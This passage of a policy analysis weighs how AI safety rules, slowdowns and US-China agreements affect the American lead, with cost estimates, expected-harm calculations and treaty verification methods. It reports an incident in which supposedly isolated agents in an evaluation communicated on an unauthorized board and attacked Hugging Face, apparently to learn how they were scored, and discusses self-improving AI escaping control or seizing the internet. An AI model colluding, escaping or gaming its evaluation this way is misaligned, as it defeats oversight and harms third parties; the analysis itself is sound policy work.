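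The June order is much closer to the case where regulation slows developers only a little. Developers can keep training models, and they can use a finished model for their own research while the government tests it. The review may also overlap with safety tests they would have run anyway.

The difference grows when reviews are frequent. A company that releases three models a year and stops all work for 30 days before each release would lose 90 days, which could erase the lead by the end of the first year. If the company keeps working during the reviews, each model comes out a month late, but the delays do not accumulate because work on the next model stays on schedule.

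Customers would still wait the full 30 days, and a Chinese competitor could win some of them. So a review sets a developer back more in the competition for sales than in the competition to build the best model. A later release would also delay distillation by Chinese developers.

### What safety rules cost in compute

Complying with rules also costs money that a company could have spent on chips. Scott Alexander estimates how much in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years.

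Alexander then considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Their requirements for the largest developers include publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes that OpenAI would have to spend $25 million. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost.

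People at AI labs told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for rules that safety advocates may want next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. If training became 2 percent more expensive, the American advantage in compute would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

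His figures can be turned into time. If tenfold compute is worth a lead of T, and each further multiplication of compute is worth the same amount of time, then:

time lost = T × log₁₀(old advantage ÷ new advantage)

With T between one and two years, the formula gives these results:

| Change | American advantage in compute | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2 percent to training costs | 10 → 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
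| Safety rules add 10 percent | 10 → 9.1 | 15 to 30 days |
| A fifth of American compute never gets built | 10 → 8 | 5 to 10 weeks |
| The United States sells China many more advanced chips | 10 → 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The 2 percent figure and the effect of chip sales come from Alexander, who takes the second from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The other two rows are illustrations. Anyone who worries about losing a few days to safety rules should worry far more about losing a year to chip sales. The comparison supports Alexander's complaint that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also want to sell chips to China.

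A tenfold advantage in compute may provide a shorter lead than Alexander thinks, since measurements put Chinese models only three to ten months behind. That would shorten every estimate in the table but not change the proportions. Rules that add 2 percent to costs would still reduce the lead from compute by a little under 1 percent.

The weakest part of the estimate is the 1 percent figure, which rests on the impressions of a few unnamed people. The figure also covers only reporting and testing. A government that could refuse permission to release a model might cost a developer far more than 2 percent, and Alexander accepts that much stricter rules could one day slow American AI substantially.

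### Rules that could protect the lead

Some rules could make the lead last longer. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and Alexander calls it the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in force. City Journal's *On AI, More Understanding, Less Regulation* is wary of regulation in general, but it calls the labs' security severely insufficient and notes that Google DeepMind graded its own below level three out of five.

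A rule can slow American AI developers and still leave the United States further ahead if it prevents enough theft. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that China steals the best American model and wipes out a 90-day lead. A security rule that halved the chance would save nine days of lead a year on average, more than the total delay that Alexander's figures imply for all the safety rules. The 20 percent is invented, and a duty to report security practices may not prevent any theft. Stricter security could also slow research, for instance if engineers needed approval to look at each other's work.

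Rules that slow American companies could also slow Chinese ones. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarizes an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat pulling China on water skis. According to the analysis, China would slow down with the United States because Chinese developers distill American models. Arbel and Tokson agree that racing ahead often helps rivals. One of their examples is Google, which in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google.

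The comparison with a water skier overstates how dependent China is, since Chinese labs also make their own discoveries. But if some of their progress depends on American releases, a month's delay in the United States shortens the American lead by less than a month.

Dorsey, who argues against preemption, also wants the United States to beat China. Dorsey argues that China can order people to use AI, while the United States has to persuade them. In one survey, 83 percent of people in China considered AI products more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent of Americans. In another, 81 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use. Overriding state laws without replacing them could therefore slow adoption. Dorsey wants Congress to pass federal standards before overriding the state laws that conflict with them.

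These surveys are fairly weak evidence. People who say a law would increase their trust in AI may not use it more after the law passes, and Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. Still, the administration's Action Plan attributes part of America's slow adoption of AI to distrust and a lack of standards, so the plan's supporters can't easily dismiss Dorsey's argument.

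Arbel and Tokson object more broadly that talk of a race replaces the usual weighing of costs and benefits. Governments regulate medicines, cars and toxic chemicals even though companies in those industries compete internationally. With AI, officials often treat a modest advantage over China as if it outweighed everything else. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He might be right about some military systems, but he would need to estimate both risks to know.

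Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead has some value, so a rule that burdens developers and prevents little harm should fail a cost-benefit test. Alexander argues that modest safety rules would pass, because halving the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe would be worth 1 percent of training costs. He adds that a disaster could lead to much harsher rules, as the September 11 attacks did for aviation.

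### Where the race argument is strongest

The race argument is much more convincing when it concerns conflicting state laws, slow construction or unpredictable government decisions. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* sets out the view that the United States needs to avoid a patchwork of state laws to compete in AI. Fifty identical laws would cost a developer little more than one, because it could send the same test results to every state. But if ten states define algorithmic discrimination in ten different ways, a company that sells hiring software may need ten assessments.

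Such costs can reach far beyond AI companies. Colorado's AI law, as legislators passed it in 2024, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. They must also tell the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander considers laws like this a bigger threat to American competitiveness than frontier safety rules. OpenAI can hire more lawyers, but a small clinic may decide not to use AI at all, and China hopes to gain ground by adopting AI faster.

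This is a good argument for a single national standard, although some people want states to keep experimenting with different rules. It does not justify removing state protections without replacing them. Opponents of new laws have argued that none are needed. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from around the start of Trump's second term, said that existing laws already covered many immediate concerns. It also played down the danger by citing signs that AI progress was slowing, but the advances of 2026 have made that argument obsolete.

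The case for faster permits is even stronger, because compute is America's largest advantage and data centers need land and electricity. If slow approvals kept a fifth of planned American compute from being built, they would shrink America's lead about ten times as much as Alexander's safety rules would. Nobody has shown that the loss would be that large, and equipment shortages can also delay projects. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers. But environmental reviews may protect people from polluted air or a drained aquifer, so the government still has to ask whether the extra compute is worth the harm.

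Investors may also avoid a country where they cannot predict the rules. In Paris, Vance credited an "open regulatory environment" for American spending on research, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. He cited an estimate that the world would spend $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half going to the United States. America also has better chips and more capital than its rivals, so it is hard to tell how much of the investment is due to light regulation.

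A fixed cost is unlikely to deter many investors. A company can plan for tests that cost 1 percent of its training budget, but planning for the Senate draft's power to block a finished model is much harder, especially if officials can change the definition of "unsafe". Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 midterms, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* links the fall to the Democrats' victory. Reuters reported that investors were also worried about financing and returns on AI spending, so the fall does not measure how much they feared regulation.

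Congress could reduce this uncertainty without giving up the power to stop a dangerous release. A law could define the abilities that justify blocking a model and let the developer release it if officials had not objected within 30 days. The deadline would limit how much the review could reduce the American lead, but the government would need enough skilled testers to find serious dangers in that time.

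## Slowing down when a rival may not

A one-month review before each release would reduce the American lead only slightly. A deliberate slowdown would reduce it more, because it is meant to delay the most capable AI and China may not slow down too. Whether the fear of authoritarian misuse counts against slowing down depends on who slows down and what everyone else does.

### Four ways to slow down

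Someone who wants to slow AI might have any of these proposals in mind:

- **A unilateral pause.** A company or a country stops building more capable models, whatever its rivals do.
- **Spending part of a lead.** The leading country keeps going at a slower pace and uses the extra time for safety work while it is still ahead.
- **Coordination among democracies.** AI companies in the United States and allied countries accept common limits, so that none of them gains by rushing.
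- **A verified agreement with China.** Both countries accept limits, and each can check whether the other keeps to them.

The fear of authoritarian misuse rules out an American pause with no end date. If China kept developing AI, it would eventually overtake the United States, however large the American lead was at the start. A pause by one company is much less risky for the country. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would keep the United States ahead, though for the same reason the pause might achieve little.

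A country that fears authoritarian misuse of AI can give up part of its lead without contradicting itself, but the size of the lead limits how much time it can gain. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and cuts its speed to two-thirds of normal, while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by a third of a month every month and runs out after 18 months. In that time, American developers make the progress that would normally take 12 months, so they gain six months for safety work, the same length as the original lead. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same six months.

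The United States could gain more time if its slowdown also slowed China, for example because Chinese developers had fewer new American models to learn from:

extra time = lead ÷ (1 − share of the slowdown that China also feels)

If a US slowdown also delayed China by half as much, a six-month lead would allow 12 extra months before China caught up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but measurements put Chinese models only three to ten months behind. The United States therefore could not gain that much time by slowing down alone unless its lead grew first or much of the delay carried over to China. The United States would still have far more compute than China after losing its lead in models, so using up that lead is less dangerous than these figures suggest.

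Coordination among democracies would use up the national lead just as quickly, because it does not bind China either. But it would let American companies, which are often one another's closest rivals, slow down without losing customers to each other. Amodei writes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Congress might have to exempt safety agreements. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already lets the president protect some defense-related agreements between companies.

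Of these proposals, only a verified agreement with China would also slow the development of AI that the Chinese government could misuse. People who most fear that government therefore have good reason to want such an agreement, as long as the verification works. If China could secretly break the agreement, it would in effect slow only the United States.

### What changed Amodei's mind

In January 2026, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By June he wanted more government control, but mainly over companies in democracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the policies he had supported, such as transparency laws and chip controls, were not enough. Mythos Preview had convinced him that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He also suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous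 weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* pointed out that his essay still presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that walls itself off from autocracies.

Two developments then persuaded Amodei that the whole industry should slow down. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds still better AI, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

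The other was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated it, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

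The incident is good evidence that agents can work together against their developers' wishes, but much weaker evidence for Amodei's timetable, since breaking into one company is far easier than holding millions of computers against people trying to get them back. Amodei also argued that the problem was not unique to OpenAI, because similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

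He had also come to think that developers could make better use of extra time. When activists first called for a pause in 2023, he saw little point in it, because models then could not deceive people or act independently to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

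These reasons all concern the danger of going fast and the value of going slowly. They do not answer the objection Amodei himself had raised in January, that autocracies would keep going. His three-step plan tries to deal with that separately:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever other companies did.
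2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The steps need not happen in this order, and under the plan the first two do not depend on China. Amodei believes companies could slow down without giving up the American lead. Whether he is right depends on how long they slow down, which he does not specify. The lead might survive a slowdown of a few months, but probably not one of two years unless China cooperated.

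In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and pace progress across the frontier. Amodei also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

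The speed limit would be the hardest of these to write into law. Legislators could cap the computing power that a company gives to automated research, or require people to approve each new generation of models. A cap is easier to measure, but a company could get around it by finding more efficient methods. Human approval might mean little if the approvers could no longer follow the research.

In Part 2, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His disagreement with people who want a halt therefore depends on whether safety research can succeed in time.

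### Trump's refusal and the case for a halt

Trump did not accept even a moderate slowdown. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI.

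This is the simplest form of the race argument, and it makes most sense for someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely or that slowing down would do little to prevent it. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that also bound China, since that could preserve the lead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that it was Xi Jinping who publicly urged safeguards at the same summit. But Xi did not offer to slow down either, and his government had dismissed American calls to do so. The Communist Party may also largely mean its own control when it speaks of keeping AI "under human control".

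Other critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want an international treaty that puts advanced chips in monitored facilities and bans research that would make superintelligence easier to build. An October 2025 public statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

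If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an authoritarian lead in superintelligence would not produce a dictatorship, because the dictator could not control the AI either. China would then have as much reason to stop as the United States. But they do not want the United States to stop alone, since a superintelligence built in China would be just as deadly. Their proposal therefore needs verification even more than Amodei's does, because they think a country that breaks a ban on superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas one that breaks a pacing agreement might gain a few months.

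Their argument for a halt is much weaker if careful developers have a fair chance of controlling very capable AI. A halt would then delay medicines and other benefits for a long time to avoid a danger that a shorter slowdown might have dealt with. Governments would also have to enforce the halt against anyone who thought a slowdown was enough. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, cites these benefits as one reason for rejecting a halt.

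### When a slowdown is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let L be the harm from losing control of AI, and A the harm from an authoritarian lead. Suppose that at full speed the chance of each is 10 percent. Slowing down cuts the chance of losing control to 6 percent but raises the chance of an authoritarian lead to 18 percent. The expected harm is then:

full speed: 0.10L + 0.10A

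slowing down: 0.06L + 0.18A

Slowing down is better if 0.04L is greater than 0.08A, which means that losing control must be more than twice as bad as an authoritarian lead. If it is three times as bad, and we count an authoritarian lead as 1, the expected harm is 0.40 at full speed and 0.36 with a slowdown. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.20 at full speed and 0.24 with a slowdown. More generally, slowing down is better if:

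L ÷ A > rise in the chance of an authoritarian lead ÷ fall in the chance of losing control

All these percentages are invented, but changing them shows which facts matter most:

| Case | Chance of losing control | Chance of an authoritarian lead | L ÷ A must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% → 6% | 10% → 18% | 2 |
| China slows too, and checks usually catch cheating | 10% → 5% | 10% → 12% | 0.4 |
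| The American lead is wider | 10% → 6% | 4% → 6% | 0.5 |
| China is slower or has other aims | 10% → 6% | 5% → 6% | 0.25 |
| China keeps going and takes few precautions | 10% → 9% | 10% → 18% | 8 |

Verification helps because the United States loses ground only if China cheats undetected. If the chance of that is one in four, the eight-point rise in the starting case shrinks to two points. An agreement also makes Chinese AI less likely to escape control, so the chance of losing control falls further. With both changes, slowing down would be worthwhile even if an authoritarian lead were twice as bad as losing control.

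The last case is the best argument against slowing down alone. AI can escape control in any country, so American caution removes only the American part of the danger. If most of the danger came from reckless developers elsewhere, the United States would give up its lead and gain very little safety.

Amodei's first reason for slowing down affects both sides of the calculation. If AI is improving itself, going fast is more dangerous, and a slowdown might cut the chance of losing control by 8 points instead of 4. But a month's delay also gives up more progress than it used to. If that doubled the rise in the chance of an authoritarian lead as well, from 8 points to 16, losing control would still have to be more than twice as bad as an authoritarian lead to justify slowing down, even though faster progress makes the decision more urgent.

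People also disagree about how bad the two harms would be. Anyone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone will probably consider it far more than twice as bad as a Chinese lead. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also out of control, and they did little damage. An authoritarian lead could likewise mean anything from a few months in which China has slightly better chatbots to a permanent world dictatorship. L and A should therefore be averages over mild and terrible outcomes. If one authoritarian lead in five became a lasting dictatorship, and the others did little harm, A would be about a fifth of the harm from such a dictatorship.

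The calculation leaves out the harm from delayed benefits. With that harm as D, slowing down is better in the starting case only if 0.04L is greater than 0.08A + D. A delay of a few months adds little harm, but during a 20-year halt, many people could die whom better medicine might have saved.

### What governments have agreed to

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to slow down. According to Ifeng, a Chinese news site, China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place as part of trade talks shortly before the September 2026 summit. At the summit, the two countries agreed to hold a separate AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue",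 after Trump's preferred name for AI.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argued that the governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

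One case shows why such a habit could matter. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a blog post on a Chinese business site, retells a September CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during that spring's conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. The post suggests that this incident led to the new channel, but neither government has connected the two, and their closeness in time is weak evidence of a link.

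A channel for AI incidents might not have helped in that case. The Americans did not know AI had made a mistake until the senior analyst caught it, and by then they no longer needed to call Beijing. An ordinary military hotline would have been more useful, because officers could have asked about the ship without knowing where the error came from. The AI channel is better suited to a case like the Hugging Face attack, in which a developer finds that its agents have escaped and can warn other countries what to look for.

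The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that it is also unclear who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November talks to define serious risks and decide how quickly each side must report an incident, what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. Without such rules, a government could hide an embarrassing escape and claim it fell below the threshold.

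On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims for a dialogue with China on AI. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted more coordination to guard against AI's security risks. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a person involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent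 says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue met in November. An opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described it as scheduled for that month. Abiri thought the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

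The Trump administration has supported some of what Amodei proposed through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. As Amodei notes in Part 2, the accord calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. Before anyone writes a law, a voluntary arrangement could help governments learn what evaluators need to see. But it is a weak basis for pacing, because a company is most tempted to leave when the evaluators want to delay a valuable model, and its competitors would have to trust it to stay.

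Britain has proposed an agreement with more members. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

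The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so the compact would reach beyond the democracies in Amodei's second step. That makes it more useful against loss of control, which threatens every member, but harder to make binding, since the G20 works by consensus. The compact might still help build a common vocabulary. If members agreed on what counts as a serious incident, for example, the United States and China could use the same definition in their own channel.

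### What each side could check

Arms control agreements have worked best when they limited things that inspectors could count. Under a 1987 treaty that banned certain missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons program after signing it.

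Only some parts of AI development are easy to observe from outside. Frontier training needs large data centers, which use a great deal of electricity and show up in satellite images, but the algorithms and weights are only information. Unlike a missile, which has to physically leave a factory, a model can be copied to another country over a cable.

Satellites could reveal a huge undeclared data center, but they could not measure it precisely enough to enforce an exact limit. Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger was about four times its low estimate. If a treaty set a cap between the two, inspectors would have to go inside to determine whether Huawei was complying.

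The researcher Yonadav Shavit described in 2023 how such inspections might work. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, in a form that inspectors could later check. Developers would keep detailed enough records of each training run to show that it had produced the weights in the snapshot. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large supply.

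Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If they pick chips at random, their chance of finding at least one that a secret project used is:

1 − (1 − share of chips in the project)^(number of chips examined)

If a project used 2 percent of a country's registered chips, inspectors who examined 150 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of finding one that the project used. The same sample would be enough in a country with ten times as many chips, because the chance depends on the project's share. But if the project used chips missing from the register, inspectors would find nothing, however many they examined. A treaty would therefore depend heavily on an accurate count of chips at the start.

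| What a treaty might limit | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centers | Satellite images, power use, visits | Many small sites linked together |
| Large training runs | Records and snapshots on chips | Unregistered chips |
| Speed of AI-driven research | Evaluators inside each lab | Rivals would have to admit outsiders |
| AI in military decisions | Visits and captured equipment | Software changes could remove the human |

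Pacing is harder to check than a limit on chips because it concerns how quickly models improve. Two labs with the same computing power might advance at very different speeds, and nobody outside can test a model that its developer keeps secret. The most direct solution would be placing Amodei's evaluators in Chinese labs as well. Beijing is unlikely to let METR into DeepSeek, and Washington would be just as reluctant to let Chinese officials into OpenAI, where they might learn how to build better models.

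As a less intrusive first step, each country could use its own evaluators and share agreed test results with the other, while inspectors from a neutral country checked a sample. A government could still falsify results, but it would need the cooperation of many engineers, any of whom might reveal it. The promise to keep humans in military decisions would be much harder to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army could convert one into the other with a software update during a war.

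### How chip controls affect an agreement

Chip controls can make an agreement easier to verify. A country with fewer advanced chips needs longer to gather enough for a secret training run, and inspectors can start their count from sales records. The location checks that Congress wants for exported chips could also help inspectors find chips that have moved.

But the controls have created a smuggling trade that would make any count of chips less accurate. If billions of dollars' worth of restricted servers have secretly reached China, their owners have a strong reason not to register them. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreigners would find harder to track than Nvidia's sales. An amnesty for owners who declare smuggled chips might improve the register, though it would reward people who broke the rules.

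The controls also affect whether China wants an agreement, because they add to its suspicion that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind. The US limit on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new restrictions to test the fragile détente. According to Huxiu, American officials kept chip controls off the agenda of the September talks. That made it easier to start talking about incidents, but it excluded the subject China most wanted to discuss.

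Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while seeking China's cooperation. Under his plan, both countries would slow down somewhat, but China would also remain short of chips. China could still gain if it feared losing control of AI, or feared that a faster United States would soon dominate it. If those fears were not enough, the United States would have to offer more, most obviously access to chips.

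Relaxing the controls first would be risky, because chips already in China would keep working if the agreement collapsed. The United States could instead sell chips only to Chinese data centers that had already admitted inspectors, and stop new sales if the inspections stopped. China might refuse, since its regulators have discouraged companies from depending on Nvidia. It would also want assurance that Washington would keep selling as long as China complied, but a future president or Congress could withdraw that assurance.
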